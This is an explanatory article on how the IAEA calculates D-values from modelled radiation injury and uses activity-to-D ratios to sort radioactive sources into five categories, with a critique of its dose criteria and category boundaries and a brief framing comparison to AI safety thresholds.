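# How the IAEA ranks radioactive sources by modelled harm, and whether AI thresholds could be set the same way

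## What is a dangerous radioactive source, and why did the IAEA rank sources?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that sets safety standards for nuclear technology, sorts radioactive sources into five categories by how badly they could injure someone. A radioactive source is a quantity of radioactive material that people keep for its radiation, for instance to treat a tumour or check a weld. The ranking is based mainly on the D-value, which is the amount of a given radioactive substance that could kill or permanently injure a person if nobody had it under control. Regulators divide the amount in a source by the D-value, and the larger the result, the stricter the controls the IAEA recommends.

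The IAEA published this scheme in 2003, and it is still current. AI developers and lawmakers now set thresholds above which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The D-value is a well-documented example of a threshold that starts from a calculation of harm.

### Activity, dose and injury

Radioactive atoms are unstable. Sooner or later each one decays, meaning its nucleus changes and gives off radiation. Physicists call each kind of unstable atom a radionuclide and name it after its element and mass, as in cobalt-60 or caesium-137. The activity of a source is the number of decays in it per second. One decay per second is a becquerel (Bq), which is so small that people measure strong sources in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of becquerels. A source's activity falls as its unstable atoms decay. Half of the atoms in a piece of iridium-192 decay within 74 days, compared with about five years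 for cobalt-60 and about thirty for caesium-137.

Radiation injury depends on the absorbed dose, which is the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram. One gray would warm tissue by only about 0.00025 °C, but the radiation also breaks up molecules inside cells, and a few grays to the whole body can kill.

Two sources with the same activity can give different doses. According to the IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000), a caesium-137 source of 0.037 TBq gives skin that touches it about 5 Gy a minute, and a cobalt-60 source of the same activity gives about 20 Gy a minute. Skin reddens at roughly 3 Gy, a dose the caesium source delivers in about half a minute and the cobalt source in about ten seconds. Dose also falls with distance, and someone twice as far from a small source receives about a quarter as much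 in the same time.

Radiation harms people in two ways. A deterministic effect, such as a radiation burn, appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises. A stochastic effect, chiefly cancer, becomes more likely as the dose rises, but the dose does not affect how severe the cancer is. Sunlight can cause both kinds of harm. Nearly everyone with pale skin burns after enough hours in the sun, and more hours make the burn worse. Years of sun also raise the chance of skin cancer, though most people never get it.

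The IAEA based its ranking on severe deterministic effects, which are injuries that kill, threaten life or permanently reduce quality of life. Its *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003), which introduced the five categories, leaves out cancer on the grounds that the deterministic injuries from an accident or attack would probably overshadow any added cancer risk in the short term.

### Sources in use, and sources out of control

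Most of the sources that concern the IAEA are sealed, meaning that the radioactive material is permanently enclosed in a capsule or closely bonded in solid form. While the capsule is intact, the material can harm people only by irradiating them from outside the body. If the capsule leaks or breaks, people can also breathe the material in, swallow it or get it on their skin.

An industrial radiography camera is a heavy shielded box that holds a capsule of radioactive material, often iridium-192. To examine a weld, the operator winds the capsule out on a cable, and its gamma rays pass through the metal onto a film or detector. The capsule is less than a centimetre across and a few centimetres long. A teletherapy unit, which hospitals use to aim a beam at a tumour, has a somewhat larger source and much more shielding, and stands in a room with thick walls. Industrial gauges sit on pipes and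 tanks and measure the level, flow or density of their contents. Irradiators, which sterilise food and medical supplies, hold many sources, some the size of a pencil.

The activities in these devices differ enormously. The typical figures below are among those that the IAEA collected for its 2003 scheme.

| Use | Radionuclide | Typical activity (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiator for sterilising food or medical supplies | cobalt-60 | 150,000 |
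| Generator that turns the heat of decay into electricity at remote sites | strontium-90 | 740 |
| Teletherapy unit | cobalt-60 | 150 |
| Radiography camera | iridium-192 | 3.7 |
| Gauge for the level in a tank | caesium-137 | 0.19 |
| Low-dose source for treating a tumour from inside the body | iodine-125 | 0.0015 |

The irradiator has a hundred million times the activity of the iodine source. A regulator who applied the same rules to both would either burden the clinic with unnecessary paperwork or leave the irradiator badly guarded.

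These devices do little harm while somebody looks after them. The harm comes mostly from sources that nobody looks after, which specialists call orphan sources. In 2000, the IAEA used the term for sources that regulators should have controlled but never did, sources that their owners had abandoned, lost or misplaced, and sources that had been stolen or removed without permission.

A source can drop out of supervision through neglect. A gauge may run for years with little attention until dirt covers its warning label, and when the factory modernises or closes, nobody remembers that the device is radioactive. Proper disposal may be expensive, or the country may have no authorised site for it, so the owner puts the device into storage, supervision lapses, and it eventually goes for scrap. Whoever opens it finds a small, shiny piece of metal that looks as if it might be valuable, and on several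 occasions people have put such a source in a pocket. Some accidents happened even though the trefoil, the international radiation symbol, was plainly visible on the device.

The IAEA reviewed its accident records in 2000 and found that iridium-192 was the radionuclide most often involved in accidents that caused deterministic effects, followed by cobalt-60. Radiography sources caused more accidents than teletherapy sources, but teletherapy sources caused more deaths because they contain more activity and expose more people. In the worst known accidents, such as the one in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, the source's capsule had broken open.

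Losses have continued. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the IAEA's incident database held 4,626 reports for the years 1993 to 2025. These cover uranium, plutonium and contaminated scrap as well as sealed sources. The IAEA judged that 3,147 of the incidents, about two thirds, were unconnected or unlikely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most of the stolen or missing items were sources from industry, materials analysis or medicine. The IAEA suspects that thieves often want the device for its resale or scrap value, so many of the people at risk from a lost source do not know what they have.

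### From Dijon to a three-category scheme

The ranking grew out of an international conference in Dijon, France, in September 1998 on keeping radioactive sources safe and out of the wrong hands. A week after it closed, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly assembly of its member states, encouraged governments to make sure they had effective national systems for controlling sources. It also asked the IAEA's staff to report on how such systems could work well and whether states might agree on an international undertaking. The Board of Governors, the smaller body that directs the agency between assemblies, approved an action plan in September 1999.

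One of the plan's seven areas of work called for a way to categorise sources, which had high priority because other parts of the plan depended on it. For example, guidance on how countries should search for orphan sources was to wait until the IAEA had decided which sources mattered most.

TECDOC-1191, published in December 2000, set out the IAEA's first scheme, which had three categories. Category 1 covered radiography, teletherapy and irradiators. Category 2 covered brachytherapy (treatment with a source inside or next to the tumour), well logging (the use of sources to examine rock around a borehole) and gauges with high-activity sources. Category 3 covered gauges with lower-activity sources. IAEA experts ranked these uses without a formula, by comparing the material's radiation and half-life, its physical and chemical form, how people handle it, the record of accidents, and what tends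 to happen to the source at the end of its working life.

By the IAEA's figures, Category 1 therefore ranged from iridium radiography sources of 0.1 TBq to sterilisation plants of 400,000 TBq, a factor of four million. The grouping had some justification, because the experts had counted the probability of an accident as well as its severity, and radiography had the most recorded accidents. But the IAEA did not rank uses within a category, so a regulator could not use the system to decide which Category 1 sources to secure first.

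The IAEA later described the scheme as useful but limited, because it covered only some uses of sources. It gave no numerical rule for placing a source of a kind it didn't list. Regulators met again in Buenos Aires in December 2000, the month the scheme came out, and after that meeting the IAEA revised its action plan and committed to reviewing the categories. The review was also urgent because the IAEA was rewriting its Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources and needed a firm list of the sources the new code would cover.

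### A number from emergency planning

The number came from the agency's separate work on emergencies. In March 2002 the Board of Governors approved a set of requirements for nuclear and radiological emergencies, GS-R-2, which seven international organisations sponsored jointly. Some of the requirements concerned emergencies with a "dangerous source", defined as one that could, if not under control, expose someone enough to cause severe deterministic effects.

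That definition describes hazard, the harm a source could do once someone has lost control of it. Risk also includes the likelihood of losing control. Under the GS-R-2 definition, a well-guarded irradiator and a neglected one of the same activity are equally dangerous.

To apply such a definition, a planner needs to know how many becquerels make a source dangerous. The IAEA's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) explains that the D-value provides this number. The IAEA calculates two activities for each radionuclide. D1 is the dangerous activity if the material stays in its capsule, D2 is the dangerous activity if it is dispersed, and the D-value is the lower of the two. The D-value is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 2,000 TBq, nearly 70,000 times as much, for tritium, a form of hydrogen whose weak radiation hardly penetrates skin. Because D-values differ this much,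 ranking sources by activity alone would be nearly useless.

When the IAEA revised its categories, it needed a measure of this kind. It first tried the A1 and A2 values, the well-established activity limits for packages in its transport regulations, but rejected them because some, such as the artificial cut-offs for radionuclides that emit beta particles, were products of the transport rules. The IAEA then adopted the D-values, which were already available and concerned the same injuries as the new ranking. It divided each source's activity by the D-value of its radionuclide and published the five-category scheme in July 2003 as TECDOC-1344.

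The 2004 Code of Conduct, which among other things asks states to keep registers of their strongest sources, adopted the ranking's top three categories. In August 2005 the IAEA made the whole ranking part of its formal safety standards as a Safety Guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (RS-G-1.9). In a footnote to the guide, the agency acknowledges that the D-values originally came from emergency preparedness.

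The IAEA published the full derivation of the D-values in August 2006, three years after the ranking. An appendix to the 2003 report outlines the doses and situations behind the D-values, and refers to an earlier IAEA publication on emergencies for full details. In 2006, however, the IAEA conceded that it had not fully described the basis for its earlier lists, which covered about 65 radionuclides. A regulator in 2004 could see roughly what the agency had assumed but would have struggled to reproduce a given D-value. The 2003 report also warned against calculating a dose from a D-value, because its table did not show which dose criterion each value was based on.

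The 2006 publication extended the list to more than 400 radionuclides and set out the calculations. The D-values for cobalt-60, caesium-137, strontium-90, iodine-131 and tritium were the same as in 2003. The late publication does not seem to have exposed any error in these thresholds, though they were already part of an international code by then, and changing them would have been awkward. The IAEA also explained that it had aimed for realistic values because it thought overcautious ones could lead to unjustified spending and give the public a false idea of the danger.

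### Present status

The 2005 Safety Guide (RS-G-1.9) and the 2006 D-values are still the current editions. The IAEA wrote in 2005 that it reviews each safety standard five years after publication to see whether it needs revision, but it has not published a new edition of the guide in more than twenty years. None seems to be on the way, either. GRS's *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a German nuclear safety organisation's list of IAEA drafts, included no revision of the guide in March 2025. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) wants to base decisions on revision on a review of each standard and the safety significance of the changes, rather than on the standard's age.

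The documents related to the D-value are changing more than the D-value itself. In 2015 the IAEA replaced its emergency requirements, GS-R-2, with GSR Part 7, which it is now revising. In its proposal for the revision, the IAEA (2025) does not expect to change the numerical dose criteria for emergencies. According to GRS, the agency is also revising its guide to emergency arrangements, which has an appendix on dangerous sources. WNTI's *SSR-6 Rev. 2 Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025) reports that the IAEA's new transport regulations of December 2025 make numerous changes to the A1 and A2 values, the transport values that the agency chose not to use in 2003.

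Any change to the D-values themselves would most likely come from a research project on the security of radioactive material that the IAEA began in 2019. One of its tasks is to check whether thresholds designed for safety are a suitable basis for security against theft and sabotage, and to propose new ones if they are not. *Considering Radioactivity Thresholds Based on Security Risk*, a 2022 conference paper by Potter, Pennington and colleagues, reported that the team had not yet reached a judgement. The project's page, the IAEA's *Improving the Security of Radioactive Material throughout its Lifecycle*, still lists the work as ongoing, although it gives the end of 2024 as the expected finish.

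## Which injuries count, and what dose causes them?

To calculate a D-value, the IAEA first had to decide which injuries were bad enough to count and what dose causes each one. It could then work out how many becquerels would deliver each dose. For a given kind of exposure, halving the dose criterion halves the activity considered dangerous.

### Injuries that count as severe

In its 2006 publication on D-values, the IAEA applied its definition of a severe deterministic effect to one organ after another, leaving cancer aside.

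People who die of radiation exposure die because several organs fail. *Acute radiation syndrome caused by accidental radiation exposure*, a review of treatment, advises doctors to allow for multi-organ failure whenever the whole body has been exposed. The IAEA still set its doses organ by organ, reasoning that a person should survive if their most critical organs all stay below their thresholds.

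The red bone marrow, which makes blood cells, is the critical organ when radiation reaches the whole body from outside. When someone swallows or inhales radioactive material, the colon may matter as much as the marrow, depending on the radionuclide and its physical form. Inhaled material can also cause lung inflammation (pneumonitis), which can kill, or lung scarring (fibrosis), which the IAEA assumed would eventually be fatal.

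As the radiation dose rises, skin first reddens, then loses hair and peels. At higher doses it reaches moist desquamation, in which the outer layer comes away and leaves a raw, weeping surface, followed by blisters, ulcers and dead tissue. The IAEA counts skin damage only if it reaches moist desquamation. It regards moist desquamation over more than 100 cm², roughly the size of a palm, as potentially fatal, especially in someone with other injuries, as happened to firefighters at Chernobyl. This figure isn't settled, since the IAEA had used 600 cm² as the life-threatening area in a 2005 report on emergency criteria, written with the World Health Organization.

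Necrosis, the death of deeper tissue, is rarely fatal, but it is the most common severe injury from lost and stolen sources because people carry them in a hand or pocket. According to the IAEA, a patch of dead tissue covering 50 to 100 cm² to a depth of half a centimetre takes several operations to repair. In the hand, damage only one or two millimetres deep can leave a person unable to use that hand.

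Three other injuries count because they last. Radiation can cloud the lens of the eye, impairing or destroying sight. It can cause sterility, which the IAEA counts only if it is permanent. It can also leave the thyroid gland unable to make enough hormone. That condition is treatable and seldom fatal, but many patients need replacement hormones for life. The IAEA decided that this was enough of a loss to count, though someone else could reasonably have decided otherwise.

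### Two ways of setting the dose

The IAEA has set doses for these injuries twice. The first time, it needed D-values quickly for its 2003 ranking, so it used what it calls the expert approach. Experts relied on existing guidance, easily obtained data and their own judgement. For each organ, they chose a reference level, which is a dose they judged to be close to, but below, the true threshold for severe injury.

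The experts started with a table in the 1996 international safety standards. It listed doses, received in less than two days, at which authorities should act under any circumstances to prevent injury: 1 Gy to the marrow, 2 Gy to the eye lens, 3 Gy to the skin or reproductive organs, 5 Gy to the thyroid and 6 Gy to the lung. Some of these did not suit the new purpose. For example, the 3 Gy for skin was a dose that causes reddening, so the experts replaced it with 25 Gy.

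The later method, the risk approach, defines the threshold as the dose at which 5% of exposed people would suffer the injury. The IAEA used it in 2006 to extend the list of radionuclides and to check the earlier D-values.

The risk approach also measures dose differently. Alpha particles and neutrons do more damage per gray than gamma rays because they release their energy more densely along their paths. The IAEA therefore multiplies the absorbed dose by a factor for the type of radiation and the organ, and states the result in gray-equivalents (Gy-Eq). The factor is 1 for gamma rays, 2 for alpha particles inside the marrow and 7 for alpha particles inside the lung. *Sievert or Gray*, a paper on dose units in emergencies, explains that this weighting makes it possible to add up doses from mixed radiation. The more familiar sievert is unsuitable here because its weighting factors are meant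 for cancer.

| Organ and exposure | Injury | Expert approach (Gy) | Risk approach (Gy-Eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, distant source | any severe injury | 1 | 1 |
| Soft tissue, source against the body | tissue death | 25 | 25 |
| Skin, contamination on the surface | moist desquamation | 25 | 10 |
| Red marrow, material inside the body | marrow failure | 1 in 2 days | 0.2 in 30 days for thorium and heavier elements, 2 for others |
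| Lung, inhaled material | pneumonitis | 6 in 2 days for most beta and gamma emitters, 25 in a year for long-lived alpha emitters that dissolve slowly | 30 in 30 days |
| Colon, material inside the body | gut failure | none | 20 in 30 days |
| Thyroid, material inside the body | too little hormone | 5 | 2 |

The eye lens and reproductive organs have no separate rows in the table. A distant source irradiates them along with the rest of the body, and the IAEA treated the 1 Gy criterion as covering them.

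For a source outside the body, the two approaches use the same dose criteria, 1 Gy and 25 Gy. *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides Considered by the IAEA Code of Conduct* (Padilla, Olivas and colleagues, 2022), from Sandia, a US national laboratory, applies both approaches to caesium-137 and uses these values in each. Agreement between the approaches about a source that is dangerous mainly from outside the body is therefore weak evidence that the criteria are right.

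The criteria differ for skin, partly because the experts measured dose at a different depth. They used 0.07 mm below the surface, where conversion factors were readily available. For the risk approach, the IAEA moved to 0.4 mm because radiation bodies had recommended measuring dose at that deeper layer when assessing severe injuries.

The reference levels were also less uniform than their definition suggests. The level for marrow, 1 Gy, is well below the threshold for death, but the IAEA's 2005 Safety Guide describes the level for soft tissue, 25 Gy, as the threshold for tissue death itself. The level for alpha emitters in the lung, also 25 Gy, came from animal studies. In the guide, the IAEA described this as a dose likely to cause deaths within a year and a half, but in 2006 it interpreted the same dose as carrying about a 5% risk of pneumonitis from inhaled plutonium.

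Material inside the body poses a further problem because it keeps irradiating an organ for days or years. The natural threshold would be the intake, in becquerels, that harms 5% of those who inhale or swallow the material, but this intake varies widely between radionuclides. The IAEA put the variation at a factor of about a thousand for pneumonitis in 2005, and at eight orders of magnitude in 2006. In both years, it found that the doses the lung receives in the 30 days after a threshold intake differ by a factor of only about three. It chose 30 days because that gave the smallest spread of the periods it tried, and it set the criterion at the lowest dose in the range. For some radionuclides, the criterion is therefore up to three times stricter than the model requires.

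### The model behind the 5% threshold

The risk approach uses a formula for the probability R that a person suffers a given injury:

R = 1 − exp(−H)

H is the hazard function, a number that grows with dose. If the dose rate is constant, it is

H = ln 2 × (D / D50)^V

Here D is the dose received and D50 is the dose that would injure half of the people exposed. When D equals D50, H is ln 2, so R is one half. The exponent V is large when nearly everyone is injured at about the same dose, and smaller the more people differ in their sensitivity.

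The body can repair some of the damage if the dose arrives slowly, so D50 depends on the dose rate:

D50 = θ∞ + θ1 / dose rate

The parameter θ∞ is the D50 for an exposure too brief for repair, and θ1 describes how effective repair is. The dose rate from inhaled material changes as the material decays and leaves the body. The IAEA therefore divides the dose received in each moment by the D50 for the dose rate at that moment, adds up the fractions, and raises the sum to the power V.

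To find the threshold, the IAEA sets R to 5% and solves for the dose:

threshold dose = (θ∞ + θ1 / dose rate) × exp(−2.6 / V)

For death from marrow failure in people who receive supportive medical care, θ∞ is 4.5, θ1 is 0.1 and V is 6, with doses in gray-equivalents and time in hours. The last factor in the formula is exp(−2.6/6), or about 0.65. In a brief exposure the repair term is close to zero, so the threshold is 4.5 × 0.65, or about 2.9 Gy. At 10 mGy per hour the repair term is 0.1/0.01, or 10, so the threshold rises to 14.5 × 0.65, or about 9.4 Gy. A person would take 39 days to receive that dose at that rate.

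The risk rises steeply around the threshold. By the same formula, a brief dose of 2 Gy kills about 0.5% of people, 3 Gy about 6%, 4.5 Gy half and 6 Gy nearly everyone.

In its 2005 report, the IAEA said that experiments cannot determine a true threshold dose with certainty, so it used the dose that would injure 5% of the people exposed. That is a higher rate than its stated aim, which was a level at which the injury might appear in a few people, and only if large numbers had been exposed. The IAEA argued that actual thresholds would usually be higher, because most real exposures are slower than the brief ones it had assumed. Using 1% instead of 5% would have lowered the threshold for brief exposure of the marrow from 2.9 to 2.2 Gy. The threshold for the eye lens, where the model assumes people's sensitivity varies much more (V is 2), would have fallen by more than half, from about 0.8 to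 0.4 Gy.

B. R. Scott proposed the model in 1980, using mathematics similar to that used to predict equipment failures. Scientists working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then fitted it to data from animal experiments and human exposures. There is little human evidence on slow exposure. It includes a Mexican family of five who unknowingly lived with a cobalt-60 source in their home, four of whom died, and 23 Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout. Seven of the fishermen had estimated doses above 4 Gy, and none of them died of marrow failure. Some of the other points on the IAEA's graph of lethal dose against dose rate are expert judgements rather than observations.

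The IAEA used the central estimate of each parameter and did not account for the model's uncertainties. It considered analysis of the models' credibility to be outside the scope of its report. A threshold of 2.9 Gy is therefore best read as about 3 Gy, if the model is right.

Specialists still consider this work unfinished. The research needs listed in *Areas of research to support the system of radiological protection* include how to set exposure levels that prevent severe injury, for both brief and prolonged doses, and which part of an organ to measure the dose in. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) now has one task group on measuring doses in emergencies and another on emergencies and malicious events, according to *Fit for purpose*, a German contribution to the debate on the ICRP's new recommendations on radiation protection.

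### How cautious is 1 Gy?

The criterion for a distant source is 1 Gy to the whole body over 100 hours, or 10 mGy per hour. This is very cautious for death from marrow failure. The model's threshold is 2.9 Gy even if the whole dose arrives at once. If the dose is spread evenly over 100 hours, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 Gy, more than four times the criterion. At a constant 10 mGy per hour with no time limit, the threshold is 9.4 Gy.

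The margin is smaller for people who get little medical care. For them the IAEA gives θ∞ as 3 and θ1 as 0.07, which lowers the threshold to about 1.9 Gy for a brief exposure and 3.3 Gy over 100 hours. These figures may be more relevant to a lost source, since victims often don't know that radiation is making them ill.

The IAEA considered more than marrow failure when it chose 1 Gy. It explained in 2006 that 1 Gy was the lower bound of the thresholds for several organs, and cited the list in its 2005 report. That report gives these thresholds for a brief exposure from outside the body:

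| Organ | Injury | Dose injuring 5% (Gy-Eq) |
|---|---|---|
| Small intestine | gut failure | 12 |
| Lung | pneumonitis | 8 |
| Red marrow | marrow failure | 3 |
| Thyroid | too little hormone | 2 |
| Ovaries | permanent loss of ovulation | 1.5 |
| Testes | permanent loss of sperm production | 1 |
| Eye lens | cataract | 0.8 |

The dose for injury to the eye lens is slightly below the supposed lower bound of 1 Gy, so 1 Gy is a rounded figure. At 1 Gy, the model gives a risk of about 7% for cataract and less than 0.01% for death from marrow failure. The estimate for death shouldn't be taken literally, because 1 Gy is far below the doses at which anyone has observed deaths. Even so, a 1 Gy criterion clearly leaves a wide margin against death but essentially none against cataract.

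The table's threshold for the testes is harder to reproduce. The parameters that the IAEA lists for them in the same report (θ∞ of 2.5 and V of 10) give 1.9 Gy, almost twice the figure in the table.

The IAEA was using the figure of 1 before the organ-by-organ comparison supplied a better reason for it. The 2003 D-values were already based on it, and the 2005 Safety Guide traced it to the 1996 standards, as the marrow dose at which intervention is always justified to prevent early deaths. If the agency had started from the model and considered only deaths, it could have defended a criterion three or four times as high, and the dangerous activity for a distant source would have risen in proportion.

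### Two depths for the same injury

The 25 Gy criterion for soft tissue means little without a specified depth, because a small source on the skin gives a far higher dose to the tissue just beneath it than to tissue a little deeper. In its 2005 guide, the IAEA put the depth at 2 cm for most of the body and 1 cm for the hand. A year later, in its full account of the D-values, it put the depth at about 0.5 cm.

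The two documents also differ on what counts as a severe injury. In the guide, the IAEA reasoned that surgeons can treat tissue death in places such as the thigh without lasting harm to the patient's quality of life, as long as tissue deeper than about 2 cm receives less than 25 Gy. The 2006 account classes dead tissue half a centimetre deep as a severe injury if it covers a large enough area. The agency cites its report on the accident at Lilo, Georgia, in support of both positions.

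If dose fell with the square of distance, a source that gave 25 Gy at 2 cm would give 400 Gy at 0.5 cm. The practical difference is smaller, because in 2006 the IAEA also assumed that a source in a pocket moves about and spreads its dose over a wider area. The D-values for the common radionuclides did not change, so the discrepancy seems to lie in how the IAEA described the calculation, or in other assumptions that offset the change. The discrepancy still makes the criterion hard to check, which matters because soft-tissue injury is the most common severe harm from lost sources.

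### Injury to the foetus

The IAEA left out injuries to the foetus, although they plainly meet its definition. Radiation can cause malformations and impair mental development. Most of these effects have thresholds above 0.1 to 0.2 Gy, but a dose of 0.1 Gy between the 8th and 25th weeks after conception may cause a measurable loss of IQ. The IAEA estimates that counting these injuries would have reduced D1, the dangerous activity for a source still in its capsule, to about a tenth of its value.

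The IAEA explained that a radiological emergency would very rarely be expected to involve a woman in the most sensitive period of pregnancy, so the stricter values would be far too cautious for the vast majority of emergencies. This reason is about probability, while the rest of the calculation covers only what a source could do to someone once control is lost. The IAEA did not, for example, exclude cataracts or sterility on the grounds that few people would suffer them.

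These injuries are serious at the doses the D-value allows for. In its 2005 report, the IAEA quoted the ICRP's estimate that a foetus exposed to 1 Gy between the 8th and 15th weeks has about a 40% chance of severe intellectual disability, against about 3% without exposure. At 0.1 Gy, the ICRP considered any effect on IQ much smaller than that background rate, which gives some support to the view that a criterion ten times stricter would have been excessive. The IAEA could have chosen a criterion between 0.1 and 1 Gy.

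The stated reason also covers only injuries that the foetus survives. The IAEA's thresholds for the death of an embryo or foetus are 0.3 Gy in the first 18 days and 0.6 Gy from then until day 150. Both are below the 1 Gy criterion, yet the fatal effects used to set the D-values do not include foetal death. For decisions during an emergency, the IAEA proposed a separate limit of 0.1 Gy for the foetus.

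## How does a D-value become five categories?

A D-value alone separates sources into only two groups, dangerous and not dangerous. To rank them more finely, the IAEA divides a source's activity, A, by the D-value of its radionuclide. This A/D ratio has no unit. A ratio of 5 means the source holds five times the dangerous amount, whatever the radionuclide.

Dividing a source's activity by its D-value can reverse the order that activity alone would give. A typical thulium-170 source for radiography has an activity of 5.6 TBq, about 1.5 times the 3.7 TBq of a typical iridium-192 source. But the D-value is 20 TBq for thulium-170 and 0.08 TBq for iridium-192, so the thulium source has a ratio of 0.28 and the iridium source a ratio of 46. Among the sources that the IAEA listed in 2003, ratios ran from about one ten-millionth, for a device that analyses materials, to 19 million, for the largest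 sterilisation plants.

### The five categories

The IAEA cut this scale at ratios of 1,000, 10, 1 and 0.01.

| Category | A/D ratio | Typical sources | Danger if unshielded and out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | sterilisation plants, teletherapy units, thermoelectric generators | Probably kills someone who stays close for a few minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | radiography cameras, high-dose-rate brachytherapy | Can injure permanently after minutes to hours of handling, and may kill after hours to days nearby |
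| 3 | 1 to 10 | well-logging tools, gauges with stronger sources | Can injure permanently after some hours of handling; death is unlikely, even after days to weeks nearby |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | gauges with weaker sources, low-dose-rate brachytherapy | Might injure temporarily after many hours of handling or many weeks nearby |
| 5 | below 0.01 | permanent tumour implants, X-ray fluorescence analysers | Cannot injure permanently |

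The last column summarizes the descriptions that the IAEA wrote for the public, which leave out cancer. They mostly concern people near an intact source. The IAEA considers permanent injury unlikely if the material is dispersed, even for Category 1. A Category 5 source can still give someone more than the legal dose limit, so it needs some control. Category 5 extends down to the exemption level, the activity below which a source needs no regulation.

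### Where the boundaries come from

In an annex to its 2005 guide, the IAEA explains how it chose each boundary. The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of D, since a source above it could cause a severe injury and a source below it should not.

The boundary at 10 comes from the work on D-values, which showed that ten times the dangerous amount could threaten someone's life in a fairly short time. That boundary alone left the strongest sources, such as radioisotope thermoelectric generators (RTGs), which turn the heat of decay into electricity, in the same category as much weaker ones used in brachytherapy. The IAEA separated them with a boundary at 1,000, based on operating experience, professional judgement and lessons from accidents. It gave the same grounds for the boundary at 0.01, which divides the many uses below 1.

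The IAEA's model of death from bone marrow failure can be used to check the upper boundaries. The IAEA applies its criterion for a distant source to someone one metre away, so the dose rate at that distance is at most 0.01 Gy per hour at a ratio of 1, 0.1 Gy per hour at 10 and 10 Gy per hour at 1,000. The dose that would kill 5% of people given supportive medical care takes at least 39 days to build up at a ratio of 1, about 36 hours at 10 and about 18 minutes at 1,000.

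These times fit the public descriptions fairly well, and they support the boundary at 10. A tenfold increase in activity shortens the time more than twentyfold, because the body has less chance to repair the damage. A source that can kill in 18 minutes clearly belongs in the top category, but there is no particular reason in the model to draw the line at 1,000. At a ratio of 100, the time would be about three hours, which is also too short for most people to realise what is happening.

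A boundary at 100 would have suited the IAEA's own list better. A typical strontium-90 RTG has a ratio of 740 and a typical plutonium-238 one has a ratio of 170, so the boundary at 1,000 leaves both in Category 2 with the brachytherapy sources it was meant to separate them from. The IAEA had to move the RTGs up to Category 1 by judgement. With a boundary at 100, every typical source that it finally put in Category 1 would have qualified on its ratio alone. No typical radiography or brachytherapy source would have qualified, although the strongest cobalt-60 radiography sources, with ratios of about 250, would have.

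The boundary at 0.01 has even less to do with the calculation. Below a ratio of 1, no severe injury should occur, so the ratio no longer measures what D was designed to measure. The IAEA acknowledged this in a 2003 footnote and said it had kept D as the divisor for consistency. A source with a ratio of 0.02 is weaker than one with a ratio of 0.5, but no particular injury becomes possible at 0.01.

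Calculation therefore determines each source's position on the A/D scale, though the dose criteria behind D also involve judgement. It also fixes one of the four category boundaries and supports another. The boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01, the number of categories and the final category of many sources are matters of judgement. The IAEA itself says that the boundaries rest largely on international consensus and that weighing factors other than A/D is necessarily subjective.

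### Working out a category

Some hospitals use caesium-137 to irradiate blood before transfusion. A typical irradiator has an activity of 260 TBq, which is 2,600 times the caesium-137 D-value of 0.1 TBq and puts it in Category 1. A small one has an activity of 37 TBq, or 370 times the D-value, which on its own would put it in Category 2. The IAEA still places it in Category 1 because it prefers to keep all sources with the same use in one category where it can.

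Regulators are supposed to look up the source's use first. If the IAEA did not list that use, they calculate the ratio and compare it with those of similar sources. The IAEA suggests relying on the ratio alone when the use is uncertain, as can happen when a source crosses a border. If regulators know the use, they may adjust the result for the source's construction, physical or chemical form, portability or working conditions.

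Classifying by use also keeps a source's category from changing as it decays. An iridium-192 radiography source that starts at 3.7 TBq falls below a ratio of 10 in just over five months. The ratio alone would then put it in Category 3, but it stays in Category 2 because it is used for radiography.

When several sources stand close together, for instance in a storeroom, the regulator may treat them as one. The rule is to add up the activity of each radionuclide, divide each total by the matching D-value and add the results:

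combined A/D = (total activity of first radionuclide / its D-value) + (total activity of second radionuclide / its D-value) + …

Suppose a factory stores three caesium-137 gauges and two cobalt-60 gauges, each with an activity of 0.19 TBq. The D-values are 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, so the combined ratio of activity to D-value is 0.57/0.1 + 0.38/0.03, or about 18. Each gauge alone is in Category 3, but the five together are in Category 2.

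Counting sources together can greatly increase the ratio of activity to D-value. A gamma knife, which treats brain tumours with beams from some 200 cobalt-60 sources, typically holds 260 TBq in all. Each source has about 1.3 TBq and a ratio of about 43, which puts it in Category 2. Together they have a ratio of about 8,700, well into Category 1.

Adding ratios makes sense if one failure would put all the sources out of control at once. That is plausible for an abandoned storeroom but less so for separate machines in a large building. The IAEA leaves the regulator to decide when to add them. The sum can also mix different injuries, since one radionuclide's D-value may be based on irradiation from outside the body and another's on inhaled material. A combined ratio just above 1 therefore doesn't always correspond to a severe injury that the IAEA has modelled.

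### Sources that the IAEA moved

The IAEA reviewed the ratio-based ranking and used judgement to change some categories. Its 2003 table gives a typical activity and an assigned category for 68 combinations of use and radionuclide. For 45 of them, the assigned category is the one the ratio alone gives. The IAEA changed the other 23, about a third, moving 22 to a stricter category and one to a less strict one.

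The IAEA put all RTGs in Category 1, including small plutonium ones with ratios as low as 17. Its reasons were that RTGs often stand unsupervised in remote places and that they may contain large amounts of plutonium or strontium. Only the first reason adds new information, because the ratio already accounts for the amount of material.

The IAEA put ytterbium-169 radiography sources in Category 2 because industrial radiography has caused a relatively large number of accidental exposures. It says that some of these sources would belong in Category 3 by activity, but its own table gives a typical one a ratio of 0.62, which would put it in Category 4. Thulium-170 radiography sources also rose from Category 4 to Category 2, and no other typical source moved two categories.

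Iridium-192 is the most common radionuclide in the accident record, so the record is a weaker argument for these two than for radiography as a whole. By the IAEA's calculation, a typical ytterbium source should not cause a severe injury, even if such sources are often lost. The better argument may be that one set of rules for all radiography cameras is easier to follow and enforce.

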